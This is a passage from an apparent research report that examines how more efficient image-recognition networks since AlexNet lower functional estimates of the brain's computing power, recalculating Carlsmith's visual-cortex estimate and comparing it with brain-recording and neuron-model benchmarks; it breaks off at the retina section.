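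In the example layer, the pointwise step accounts for 12.8 of the remaining 13.3 million multiply-accumulates, so ShuffleNet reduces the computation in that step. It divides the channels into groups and mixes channels only within each group. With four groups, the step needs a quarter as many multiply-accumulates, and ShuffleNet uses the saved computation to add more channels. *ShuffleNet* reports that going from one group to four lowered the error from 45.1% to 41.6% with the total held at 38 million multiply-accumulates.

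If every layer divides its channels into the same groups, information in one group never reaches the others. ShuffleNet therefore reorders the channels between layers so that each new group gets some channels from every old one. This reordering requires no arithmetic. With eight groups, leaving it out raised the error of the half-width network from 42.3% to 48.1%.

Li and colleagues take the same idea further in MicroNet, replacing one pointwise convolution with two grouped ones, with a shuffle in between and fewer channels in the middle. They choose the number of groups so that exactly one path connects each input channel to each output channel. With 256 channels and a fourfold reduction in the middle, there are eight groups, and the computation per position drops from 65,536 multiply-accumulates to 4,096, a further factor of 16.

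They also measured how much each change improved the score while keeping computation at 10 to 12 million multiply-accumulates. A shrunken MobileNetV2 scored 44.9%. Splitting the convolutions more finely raised this to 51.7%. Adding a new step that combines channels using weights recalculated for each photograph raised it to 58.5%, though with almost twice as many stored weights as the original. Even the first layer matters at this scale, because an ordinary one with only eight filters would take 2.7 million multiply-accumulates.

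### Choosing the size and shape

A designer can change a network's cost by changing its depth (the number of layers), its width (the number of channels) or the resolution of the picture it takes in. Doubling the depth doubles the cost, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it. Tan and Le found that changing all three together works much better than changing one. Their rule for making EfficientNet-B0 larger is:

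> depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, resolution × 1.15^φ

Here φ is the number of steps up in size. Each step multiplies the computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. Tan and Le found the three constants by trying combinations on the small network, where each trial takes little computation, and used them for all the larger ones. They say balance helps because a sharper picture contains finer patterns, which the network needs more channels to represent. Each object also covers more pixels, so the network needs more layers before one unit can take it in.

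Enlarging a network in a balanced way greatly reduces the computation needed to reach a given score. With only its resolution increased, EfficientNet-B0 reached 79.1% accuracy using 1.9 billion multiply-accumulates. EfficientNet-B1, which Tan and Le enlarged by the balanced rule, reaches the same accuracy using 0.70 billion, 2.7 times fewer. Hernandez and Brown interpret the results for larger networks as showing reductions of fivefold or more.

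The rule only resizes a network, so it needs a good one to start from. Tan and Le found theirs with an architecture search, in which a program proposes many designs, measures each one, and uses the results to propose better ones. Their program looked for the design with the highest value of:

> accuracy × (operations ÷ target)^−0.07

The target was 400 million multiply-accumulates. The exponent sets how much accuracy can be traded for fewer operations. Halving the operations multiplies the value by 2^0.07, or 1.05, so a design with half the operations of another ties with it if the smaller design's accuracy is about 5% lower in relative terms (e.g. 73% against 77%).

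MobileNetV3's designers combined a search with manual design. They started the larger version from MnasNet-A1, a network from an earlier search that needs 315 million multiply-accumulates to reach 75.2% accuracy. MobileNetV3-Large reaches the same accuracy with 219 million. *Searching for MobileNetV3* attributes 40 million of the difference to two manual changes. The designers moved one of the last layers to after the network averages over all positions, so the layer runs once per picture instead of at 49 positions. They also halved the number of filters in the first layer after noticing that many were mirror images of each other.

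### Looking at fewer pixels

In most image networks, computation grows at least in proportion to the number of pixels. Lowering the resolution is therefore an easy way to reduce computation, and it reduced MobileNetV3's accuracy less than removing channels did. TinyNet-E, a network from 2020, uses images of 106 by 106, less than a quarter of the usual number of pixels. It scores 59.9% with 24 million multiply-accumulates.

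*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveNN, a system that processes fewer pixels by working in a way closer to how people look at things. It first processes a coarse version of the whole picture. It then picks a small region to examine in detail, combines the result with what it has so far, and either picks another region or stops and answers. It examines fewer regions in easy pictures than in hard ones.

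On seven standard benchmarks, AdaptiveNN needed 4 to 8 times less computation than networks that process the whole picture, with no loss of accuracy. On recognising road signs in photographs taken from moving cars, it needed 28 times less, as one would expect when a small sign sits in a large street scene and most of the pixels are irrelevant. The 4-to-8-fold figure is more relevant to ImageNet, where the object usually fills much of the frame. The same reduction in the smallest networks would lower the figures in the table again, but Wang and colleagues aimed to reduce the computation that large networks need, and a network limited to 11 million multiply-accumulates has little to spare for deciding where to look.

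### Pruning and distillation

Another way to get a small network is to shrink a large one. Pruning removes the weights or channels that contribute least to a trained network's answers, and further training then recovers some of the lost accuracy. "Searching for MobileNetV3" used a version of this method. At each step, a program generated several slightly smaller variants of the network, each of which cut the running time by at least 1% of the original network's. It trained every variant briefly, kept the one that lost the least accuracy for the time it saved, and repeated this until the network was fast enough. The final design was then trained from scratch.

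Distillation uses the large network as a teacher. In ordinary training, the correct answer for a photograph of a husky is the single label "husky". A teacher gives a score for all 1,000 categories, which also tells the small network that this husky looks a lot like a malamute and nothing like a teapot. The small network learns from a weighted mix of the two:

> total error = (1 − α) × error against the label + α × difference from the teacher's scores

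Liu and colleagues tried three teachers on GhostNetV3, with α at 0.5:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | GhostNetV3's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| BEiTV2-B | 86.5% | 79.1% |

The small network was more accurate than its weakest teacher. But a teacher nine points better raised its score by less than one point, so the choice of teacher matters only modestly. Without any teacher it reached 77.6%, so distillation added 1.5 points without increasing the operations needed to run the network. In Tan and Le's work, EfficientNet-B1 scores two points higher than B0 but uses 1.8 times the operations. At that rate, a gain of 1.5 points is roughly equivalent to a 1.5-fold reduction in operations.

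Liu and colleagues also trained GhostNetV3 with extra parallel branches in its layers, then merged the branches after training. Merging works because each branch only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, so a single branch with the summed weights of two branches gives the same output as the two added together. The extra branches increase the computation needed to train the network but not to run it.

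### Paying with more training

Several of these savings in running a network require more computation in training. At AlexNet's score, the extremes are EfficientNet-b0, which reaches that score after 4 epochs, and MicroNet, which Li and colleagues trained for 600. The training compute figures in the table use the same formula as before, and all count multiply-accumulates to match Hernandez and Brown's totals.

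| Network | Images shown in training (millions) | Training (10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates) | Running (millions of multiply-accumulates per image) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 115 | 266 | 770 |
| EfficientNet-b0, stopped at AlexNet's score | 5 | 6 | 390 |
| ShuffleNet 0.5× | 307 | 35 | 38 |
| MicroNet-M2# | 769 | 25 | 11 |

MicroNet takes four times as much computation to train as EfficientNet-b0, but 1/35 as much to run. No single network needs the least computation for both training and running, so we can infer little about the trend in one from the trend in the other. But MicroNet takes less computation than AlexNet both to train and to run, so the reduction in running computation comes from better algorithms and not just from shifting computation to training.

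Whether the extra training is worth it depends on how often the network runs. MicroNet saves enough computation to offset its additional 19 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates of training after about 51 million images. At ten images a second, the rate that the functional method assumes for people, that takes 59 days. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, note that running networks accounts for most of the computing effort in deep learning because people run each network so many times. Companies therefore have good reason to keep using more compute in training so that networks need less to run.

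At ResNet-50's level, the saving in running computation takes more extra training. GhostNetV3 also trained for 600 epochs, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ multiply-accumulates, compared with 13 × 10¹⁷ for a standard 90-epoch run of ResNet-50. The computation needed to run the network fell 15-fold, but the computation needed to train it fell only by about half. The training figure also leaves out the extra branches, running the teacher on every training image, and training the teacher itself.

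Better training also raises the scores of old networks, so it is hard to tell how much of these savings comes from network design. Liu and colleagues cite a result in which newer training methods raised an unchanged ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 80.4%. The closest score in Tan and Le's list is EfficientNet-B2's 80.1%, which takes 1.0 billion multiply-accumulates, and ResNet-50 needs only four times as many. Training therefore probably explains much of the 11-fold gap between EfficientNet-B0 and the original ResNet-50, though newer methods might raise EfficientNet's scores too. The source of the saving doesn't affect estimates made with the functional method.

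### Operations and real speed

Cutting a network's operations tenfold rarely makes it run ten times faster. On a phone processor, the half-width ShuffleNet used 19 times fewer operations than AlexNet but ran only 12 to 14 times faster, depending on image size. *ShuffleNet* reports that cutting operations fourfold within the ShuffleNet family made the network only about 2.6 times faster. Tan and Le found that EfficientNet-B1 ran 5.7 times faster on one core of an ordinary processor than ResNet-152, which has 16 times as many operations.

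The main reason is that a processor also has to fetch numbers from memory and write the results back. In the 14-by-14 layer described above, a standard convolution does about 170 multiply-accumulates for every number it reads or writes, assuming that each number moves only once. The depthwise step does only about 4, so the processor spends much of that step waiting for data, and removing more arithmetic doesn't help. Small additions to a network can slow it for the same reason. Adding a module that reweights ShuffleNet's channels added almost no operations but slowed the network by 25 to 40%.

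MicroNet's advantage shrinks in the same way. With 12 million multiply-accumulates, it beats MobileNetV3 by 9.6 points. When Li and colleagues timed both on a server processor at 55% accuracy, MicroNet took just under 7 milliseconds and MobileNetV3 about 9.5. They designed MicroNet by hand to minimise operations, while MobileNetV3 came from an automated search for speed. They also had no fast software for MicroNet's unusual steps, so better software might recover some of the lost advantage.

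By 2026, some designers were accepting more operations to get a faster network. *MicroViTv2* (2026) reports that its small vision transformer is faster and uses less power than earlier lightweight models, despite a higher FLOP count. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) recommends measuring arithmetic, memory and time separately, and notes that the fastest network on one device may not be the fastest on another.

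The operation count is still the right measure for estimating the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are plentiful, and the 65-fold saving holds under that assumption. But a computer 65 times slower would not necessarily reach the same vision score in the same time, because running time fell by less than the operation count. On the phone, the saving in time was about two thirds of the saving in operations, and for EfficientNet-B1 it was about a third.

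Low-precision arithmetic creates the opposite problem, because it makes a network easier to run without lowering the operation count. A network normally stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Rounding the weights to 8-bit whole numbers cuts their memory use to a quarter and makes each multiplication much simpler for the chip. The number of multiplications stays the same, though strictly they are no longer FLOPs. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* reports that using 8-bit numbers lowers accuracy by less than 1%, and that combining them with pruning cuts energy use by 76% and accuracy by 3.5%.

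Networks that are already small seem to lose more accuracy when run at low precision. In *Searching for MobileNetV3*, the low-precision version of MobileNetV3-Large lost 1.4 points and ran 14 to 30% faster, depending on the phone. MobileNetV3-Small lost 2.5 points and ran only 2% faster on the oldest phone.

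## How does a whole-brain estimate change when a newer network is put in?

In the comparisons below, putting a newer network of similar accuracy into a whole-brain estimate lowers the estimate by a factor of 6 to 65. Carlsmith's 2020 calculation from the visual cortex is well suited to this test because he wrote down every number that went into it. His results run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a 30,000-fold range, so even a 65-fold drop leaves most of the new range inside the old one.

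### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a 2019 network with about 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which he calls roughly human-level. He estimates that it uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second.

Carlsmith then estimates the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons. A 1995 estimate gives the human primary visual cortex (V1) about 280 million neurons, which is 0.3% of the brain's total. Newer counts in chimpanzees are higher, with one finding 675 million neurons in V1 and another finding 737 million in the V1 of a single hemisphere. He therefore suspects that the human figure is too low, possibly by a factor of ten, and uses a range of 0.3% to 3%.

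He found no good count for the whole visual cortex, which also includes areas V2 to V5, so he uses 1 to 10 billion neurons, or about 1% to 10% of the brain. That makes the scale-up factor 10 to 100. He thinks 10 billion looks high because it would be more than half the neurons in the entire cortex. A smaller visual cortex means a larger scale-up factor, so if he is right, the upper half of each range in the table below is more likely.

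For the share of the visual cortex that classifies images, Carlsmith tries 10%, 1%, and about 0.3%, which is equivalent to 1% of V1. No piece of tissue only classifies images, so he suggests using the fraction of nerve signals devoted to the task, or of the energy used for those signals, as a loose guide to the share.

Recordings from monkeys offer one check on the smallest share, 1% of V1. In one study, the image a monkey saw explained around 28% of the variation in activity in about half of the V1 neurons, and networks trained to recognise objects could account for about half of that. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.28 by 0.5 gives 7%, a figure Carlsmith mentions but does not pursue. Using 7% instead of 1% would divide his highest estimates by seven. But predicting a neuron's activity is not the same as performing its function, and in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020),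 the neuroscientist finds it hard to say how much of the visual system's task an image-recognition network captures.

Even if we knew exactly what share of the brain does a task, scaling up from that task could give a misleading estimate for the whole brain. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many nerve signals, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test of the brain than mental arithmetic, because spotting food and predators is closer to what the brain evolved to do.

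For the allowance for shortfall, Carlsmith again tries three values:

- **10**, for sharper pictures. The optic nerve carries signals from about a million cells, and a typical network takes in about 150,000 numbers. The ratio is about 7, which he rounds up.
- **100**, for coping with unfamiliar photographs. BiT-L, a much larger network that does this better, needs about 100 times as many FLOP as EfficientNet-B2.
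- **1,000**, for BiT-L plus another factor of ten for further improvements. He says he more or less made up the extra ten.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Allowance for shortfall | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Task share | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Scale-up factor | 10–100 | 10–100 | 10–100 |
| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

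In the middle case, 10¹⁰ times 100 is 10¹². Dividing by 1% gives 10¹⁴ for the visual cortex, and multiplying by 10 to 100 gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ for the whole brain.

Carlsmith appears to count each multiply-accumulate as one FLOP, since his figure of 10⁹ matches the 1.0 billion multiply-accumulates that Tan and Le list for EfficientNet-B2. Counting two FLOP for each would double every result in the table. The comparisons below use his count to keep his published figures recognisable.

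### Changing only the network

Carlsmith puts ResNet-152, a network from 2015, at about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image. At ten images a second, it needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, compared with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for EfficientNet-B2. If he had used ResNet-152 and changed nothing else, all three of his results would have been ten times higher, and the middle one would have been 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The same substitution works for any network with a published operation count. With the middle case's settings, each operation per image adds between 1 million and 10 million FLOP/s to the whole-brain estimate. The table shows the results for four pairs of networks. The figures for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 are approximate and come from *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?* (2026).

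| Network | Year | Top-1 accuracy | Operations per image (millions) | Whole-brain estimate, middle case (FLOP/s) | Fall within the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 57.2% | 720 | 7 × 10¹⁴–7 × 10¹⁵ | |
| MicroNet-M2# | 2021 | 58.2% | 11 | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 65-fold |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 | 69.8% | 1,800 | 2 × 10¹⁵–2 × 10¹⁶ | |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 72.2% | 300 | 3 × 10¹⁴–3 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |
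| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76.0% | 4,100 | 4 × 10¹⁵–4 × 10¹⁶ | |
| GhostNetV3 1.3× | 2024 | 79.1% | 269 | 3 × 10¹⁴–3 × 10¹⁵ | 15-fold |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | not given by Carlsmith | 10,000 | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 2019 | 80.1% | 1,000 | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ | 10-fold |

The first pair comes closest to holding accuracy fixed. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives AlexNet a slightly higher score of 58%, but MicroNet's score is still higher. In the second and third pairs, the newer network is two to three points more accurate than the older one, so a network that only matched the older score could probably use fewer operations. The fall at a fixed score is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

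Carlsmith's figures alone don't show whether ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B2 are equally accurate. ResNet-101, a shallower relative of ResNet-152, scores 77.4%, nearly three points below EfficientNet-B2. ResNet-152 is probably somewhat less accurate than EfficientNet-B2 as well. If so, the tenfold figure also understates the fall at equal accuracy.

The estimates can only be compared within a pair. AlexNet is seven years older than EfficientNet-B2 and much less efficient, but it gives a lower whole-brain figure because it does the task much worse. Carlsmith chose his allowance of 100 for EfficientNet-B2. AlexNet would need a larger one, but nobody knows how much larger. So although the table shows that MicroNet lowers an AlexNet-based estimate 65-fold, 10¹³ is not a serious estimate of the brain's computing power.

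Recent networks designed to run efficiently on actual hardware, such as the one in *MicroViTv2* and the LowFormer family in *Beyond MACs* (2026), do not necessarily lower the estimate, even when they are better for their users.

Progress since 2019 has been modest at the accuracy of EfficientNet-B2, Carlsmith's starting point. GhostNetV3 comes within a point of that accuracy with about a quarter of the operations, but part of the saving comes from its lower accuracy. An EfficientNet as accurate as GhostNetV3 would need 2.6 times as many operations. If the same ratio holds at EfficientNet-B2's accuracy, 2024 software would lower Carlsmith's middle estimate from 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ to about 4 × 10¹⁴–4 × 10¹⁵.

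### The allowance may cancel the saving

All of these recalculations keep the allowance at 100 when the network changes, which is harder to justify than keeping the size of the visual cortex fixed. The allowance is the compute BiT-L needs per image, about 10¹¹ FLOP, divided by the 10⁹ FLOP EfficientNet-B2 needs. The middle estimate multiplies EfficientNet-B2's figure by this ratio, so it is really an estimate from BiT-L.

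Suppose a new network matches EfficientNet-B2's ImageNet score with 10⁸ FLOP. BiT-L still needs 10¹¹ FLOP, so the ratio between them rises from 100 to 1,000 and the middle estimate doesn't change. That estimate falls only if the new design also reduces the compute needed to match BiT-L on unfamiliar photographs.

The low estimate is different because its tenfold allowance is for picture size. Carlsmith notes that a network's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, so the new network would need about the same tenfold increase as the old one. The low estimate would therefore fall by the full reduction in computation, to 10¹²–10¹³. The high estimate also includes BiT-L's computation, so it would change in the same way as the middle one.

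The ImageNet savings therefore lower Carlsmith's low case directly, while his middle and high cases depend on savings in networks that generalise better.

### How large the fall is beside the guesses

The result varies 10-fold across Carlsmith's neuron counts and another 33-fold across his task shares, which range from 10% down to 0.3%, for a combined factor of about 330. The allowance multiplies that by another 100, to about 33,000.

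Better software cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's score 65-fold over nine years, or about six halvings. The task share and scale-up factor together make the brain estimate uncertain by a little more than eight halvings, so the software effect is only a little smaller than that uncertainty. The 15-fold fall at ResNet-50's score is about four halvings, or about half of the uncertainty, and the 2.6-fold update to Carlsmith's own figure is small by comparison.

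The choice of task also has a large effect. Carlsmith mentions EfficientDet-D7, a network that marks the positions of several objects in a picture, whereas EfficientNet-B2 only names one. EfficientDet-D7 needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Choosing its task would raise the starting figure by more than any fall in the table above, though someone would then have to decide what counts as human-level performance and what the task share is.

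The software effect matters more when comparing estimates made at different times. If both estimates use the same task share and neuron counts, dividing the later one by the earlier one cancels those guesses, however wrong they are, and the ratio depends only on the networks. A guess about the visual cortex could also be too high or too low, while the lowest known operation count for a fixed score can only stay the same or fall.

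The choice of network also affects what Carlsmith concludes from his calculation. He points out that a whole-brain estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires the pessimistic assumption that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about 0.1% of the FLOP that a model covering 1% of V1 would need. This is part of why he thinks the mechanistic range, which ends at 10¹⁷, is not far too low. If he had made the same argument in 2015 using ResNet-152, the required figure would have been 1%, which is easier to believe, so the argument would have reassured him less.

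### A second estimate, from a much larger network

A post on an internet forum, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, makes the calculation with CoAtNet-7, a network from 2021. Its author wanted a state-of-the-art network to compare with V1, and CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image. The post uses ten images a second and scales up by neuron count, with 280 million neurons in V1 and 86 billion in the brain:

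> 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 × (86 billion ÷ 280 million) = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This estimate falls inside Carlsmith's middle range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, but the agreement is mostly luck. CoAtNet-7 needs 2,600 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2, but a smaller multiplier offsets the increase. The post multiplies the network's FLOP/s by only about 300 to reach the whole brain, compared with 100,000 to 1 million in Carlsmith's middle case, because it treats the network as doing all of V1's work and adds no allowance for shortfall.

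Putting EfficientNet-B2 in the post's formula would give 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Both authors describe their network as roughly as good as people at recognising images, but the newer network gives a result 2,600 times higher.

The post's author warns that the method gives no sharp limits and does "not tell you whether algorithms could do things much cheaper". The author came to doubt the premise while collecting the numbers and nearly didn't publish the estimate as a result. CoAtNet-7 takes in still pictures of about a quarter of a million pixels (512 by 512), while the eye has about 120 million rods, its receptors for dim light. The visual system also combines blurred fragments into a picture as the eyes move, follows motion, and builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, though perhaps not in V1.

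The scale-up is uncertain here too. V1 makes up about 1% of the brain's volume but only 0.3% of its neurons, so scaling by volume instead of neuron count would cut the result to about a third. The post also estimates the compute used for learning by dividing the FLOP used to train CoAtNet-7 by 18 years of life, then scaling up. It reports 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but its inputs give about twice that.

### What an estimate has to state

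The functional method estimates how much computation the brain's work would take with software as efficient as a particular network, so the estimate depends on when that network was made. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate, for example, reflects the software of 2019. In an appendix, he considers the related idea of counting only the FLOP/s needed by systems that people can actually build. He thinks functional estimates are especially relevant to the first such systems that match people.

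The two estimates look quite different once their assumptions are side by side:

| | Carlsmith, middle case | *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network and year | EfficientNet-B2, 2019 | CoAtNet-7, 2021 |
| Score | about 95% top-5 on ImageNet | none given |
| Images per second | 10 | 10 |
| Operations per image | 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| Brain region | visual cortex, 1–10% of neurons | V1, 0.3% of neurons |
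| Task share | 1% | 100% |
| Allowance for shortfall | 100 | 1 |
| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

Each estimate has to state the network's score as a number on a named test, because networks described as "human-level" can differ by a factor of thousands in the computation they need. It also has to state the image rate, because the estimate is proportional to it.

The operation count depends on what counts as an operation. Besides the factor of two between FLOP and multiply-accumulates, the count changes if it leaves out multiplications by zero, which a computer could in principle skip. Carlsmith cites a claim by Cerebras, an AI chip maker, that ordinary hardware wastes 50% to 98% of its multiplications. Leaving those out would lower the count 2- to 50-fold without changing the network.

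A later reader needs these entries to tell whether a lower figure in a newer estimate comes from better software or from a different guess about the brain. With all of them, the reader can also replace the network, check whether the allowance still fits, and keep the rest.

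## Do the savings hold on tests closer to what the visual system does?

On tests stricter than ImageNet accuracy, the clearest saving is in predicting when a simulated brain cell will fire. A 2023 model does this as well as a 2020 model while using roughly a thousandth of the computation. Small models can also predict recorded activity in the visual cortex nearly as well as very large ones, though the researchers measured size in stored weights, not FLOP. Carlsmith's figures show roughly how much computation a good score on unfamiliar photographs required in 2020, but not how that amount has changed. Estimates based on the retina have risen by a factor of 10,000 or more because the newer models attempt a harder task.

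### Distorted and unfamiliar photographs

ImageNet's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs, so a network can score well by relying on whatever tends to accompany an object in that collection, such as a typical background. Scoring well this way is harder on altered or unfamiliar pictures.

Carlsmith describes a 2018 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and compared their answers with those of image networks. The networks beat people by more than 5% on pictures like those used in training, but people generally did better than the networks when the experimenters altered the pictures.

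Networks also do worse on unaltered photographs from a new source. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of real-world photographs without some of the regularities of earlier collections. Networks scored 40 to 45% lower on it than on other tests. A year later, Kolesnikov and colleagues used BiT-L, the large network behind Carlsmith's allowance of 100, to raise the best result by 25%, to 80% top-5 accuracy.

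That allowance is a poor measure of how much extra computation robustness requires, because BiT-L is also more accurate on ImageNet and its designers weren't trying to save computation. A better comparison would use altered photographs to test a small and a large network with equal ImageNet accuracy. If the small one did just as well, the 65-fold and 15-fold savings at fixed ImageNet scores would probably carry over to such photographs. The savings would shrink if small networks reach their scores by leaving out abilities that ImageNet doesn't test.

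To measure a trend, we would need to fix an ObjectNet score, such as 80%, and record the fewest operations needed to reach it each year. BiT-L provides one data point, for 2020. Carlsmith's evidence on robustness all dates from 2018 to 2020, so it can't show how far the gap between people and networks has closed since.

Adding more categories would also make the test stricter. People can plausibly recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of 30,000, which its own author considers generous. People also know about 5,000 faces on average. Scoring more categories need not add much computation in itself. EfficientNet-B0's last layer turns 1,280 numbers into 1,000 scores, which takes 1.3 million multiply-accumulates. Producing 30,000 scores would take 38 million, which adds about a tenth to the network's total of 390 million. The larger increase would come from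 the earlier layers, if they had to detect finer detail to tell the extra categories apart.

Even a perfect score on such a test would cover only part of vision. Kate Storrs, a neuroscientist Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020, thinks naming the main object in a picture is a tiny portion of what the visual system can do. She guesses that the brain recognises objects only after working out a three-dimensional scene, including depths, materials and what one could do with each object. Training a network only to name objects doesn't push it to work out such a scene, so its fragility doesn't surprise her. But she also points out that human vision is less rich than it seems, since people don't see sharply or in colour at the edges of their view.

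### Agreement with the brain and with behaviour

A different kind of test compares a network with the brain directly. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then check whether they can predict the animal's neural activity from the numbers inside the network. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, did this with more than 600 networks. The ventral stream, the pathway that recognises objects, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

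They trained all the networks themselves so that they could vary network size and training data separately. The networks included ResNets, EfficientNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXts (a 2022 family), with versions of ResNet-18 from one sixteenth to four times the normal width. The training sets ranged from one picture per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, which has 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories.

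For V4 and IT, the recordings covered 2,560 pictures and came from 88 and 168 electrodes. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a linear formula that predicted each electrode's signal from one layer of the network, using 90% of the pictures, and tested it on the other 10%. A separate behavioural test used 240 pictures to check whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. A score of 1 is the highest the data allow. The fitted curves are:

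> behavioural score = 1 − 1.29 × C^−0.07
>
> neural score = 0.43 − 0.55 × C^−0.07

Here C is training compute in units of 10¹³ FLOP. With unlimited compute, the behavioural score would approach 1, but the neural score would never pass 0.43. Even the behavioural score rises slowly. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about four times the compute of a standard ResNet-50 training run, the formula gives 0.51. Reaching 0.9 would take around 10²⁹ FLOP, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

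Gokce and Schrimpf describe the neural score as already levelling off, but their formula doesn't show this well. It has the same exponent as the formula for the behavioural score, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP it gives 0.22, only half the limit. One of the printed numbers may be wrong. Their other fits put the limit between 0.44 and 0.50, so the low limit is better supported than the exact shape of the curve.

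Newer designs are not always more efficient by this test. ResNets and EfficientNets matched the recordings fairly well even before training, while vision transformers and ConvNeXts needed much more training data to catch up. All the families eventually reached similar scores. Agreement with the brain would therefore have been little reason to replace a ResNet with a vision transformer.

The study measures training compute, so it doesn't show how many FLOP per image a given level of agreement requires, but its results suggest that this number grows slowly. Gokce and Schrimpf calculate that, with ten times as much training compute, agreement is highest when the network trains on about 5.5 times as many pictures and has only 1.8 times as many weights. The extra pictures don't increase the compute needed to run the finished network.

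Other work also finds that large networks have little advantage here. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* finds that very deep networks match recordings from mice no better than shallow ones do. Among networks trained to tell individual pictures apart, AlexNet predicted the recordings better than the ResNets and VGG16 did. VGG16 needs about 20 times as many operations as AlexNet. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports that compressed versions of an image network predicted people's brain-scan responses better than the full network did in parts of V1 to V4.

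These results make the brain-recording test an odd benchmark for efficiency. Networks that recognise objects better also tend to match brain recordings better, but Carlsmith notes that this link weakens among the best recognisers. A network that uses little compute can score well on the recordings because every network so far leaves much of the brain activity unexplained.

### Compact models of visual neurons

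Training a model directly on neural recordings raises its score and allows it to be much smaller. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) recorded from V4 in three monkeys over 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures. They scored models by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's response that a model explains, after correcting for how much the response varies when the same picture is repeated.

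They began with a very large model of 60 million weights. It passed each picture through part of ResNet-50, then through many small networks, and averaged the results. It reached a median R² of 0.60 on new sessions, compared with 0.45 for ResNet-50 with only a linear formula on top.

They then shrank the model by distillation and pruning. First they trained a five-layer network, with 100 filters per layer, on the large model's predicted responses to 12 million pictures. Training this small network on the real recordings alone had failed, with an R² of 0.11, because there were too few recordings. For each neuron, they then pruned the network until its accuracy fell 5% below the large model's. The compact models had a median of 164 filters. Their R² was 0.55, ten points higher than ResNet-50's, and they had about 500 times fewer weights.

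Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models on pictures designed to expose their errors, a more demanding test than most used on ordinary image networks. They used each model to create a picture that should strongly excite its neuron, then showed the picture to the monkey in a later session. The neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly as they did to random pictures. The researchers also used the models to choose tiny changes to a photograph that should raise or lower a neuron's response, and these changes had the intended effect on the real neurons.

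The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), confirms the 5,000-fold reduction from 60 million weights and also reports strong compression for V1 and IT. Carlsmith cites earlier work by Cadena and colleagues in which a three-layer network trained on V1 recordings explained 49.8% of the explainable variation, nearly as much as the 51.6% explained by a model built on a large image classifier.

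Fewer weights don't always mean fewer operations, however, because a convolution reuses each weight at every position. A compact model's roughly 12,000 weights would take about 9 million multiply-accumulates per picture if every layer used the final layer's 28-by-28 grid, and the finer grids in earlier layers would add to that. Each compact model also predicts only one neuron, whereas one pass through ResNet-50 gives features for every neuron. That pass takes 4.1 billion multiply-accumulates, about as many as 440 compact models, and V4 has far more than 440 neurons.

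Sharing work between the models could recover the saving. Cowley and colleagues found that the compact models use similar filters in their early layers and differ mainly in how they combine the results. A single network could run the shared filters once and add a small final stage for each neuron. The computation required would depend on how small that final stage can be, which can't be determined from the number of weights.

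### Why the retina estimates rose

The retina is the part of the visual system that scientists understand best, and Carlsmith uses it for a second set of functional estimates. The oldest comes from Moravec. He treated the retina as a device that detects edges and motion, and his experience with robot vision suggested that each detection takes about 100 calculations. He assumed one patch of the visual field for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve, and ten detections per patch per second:

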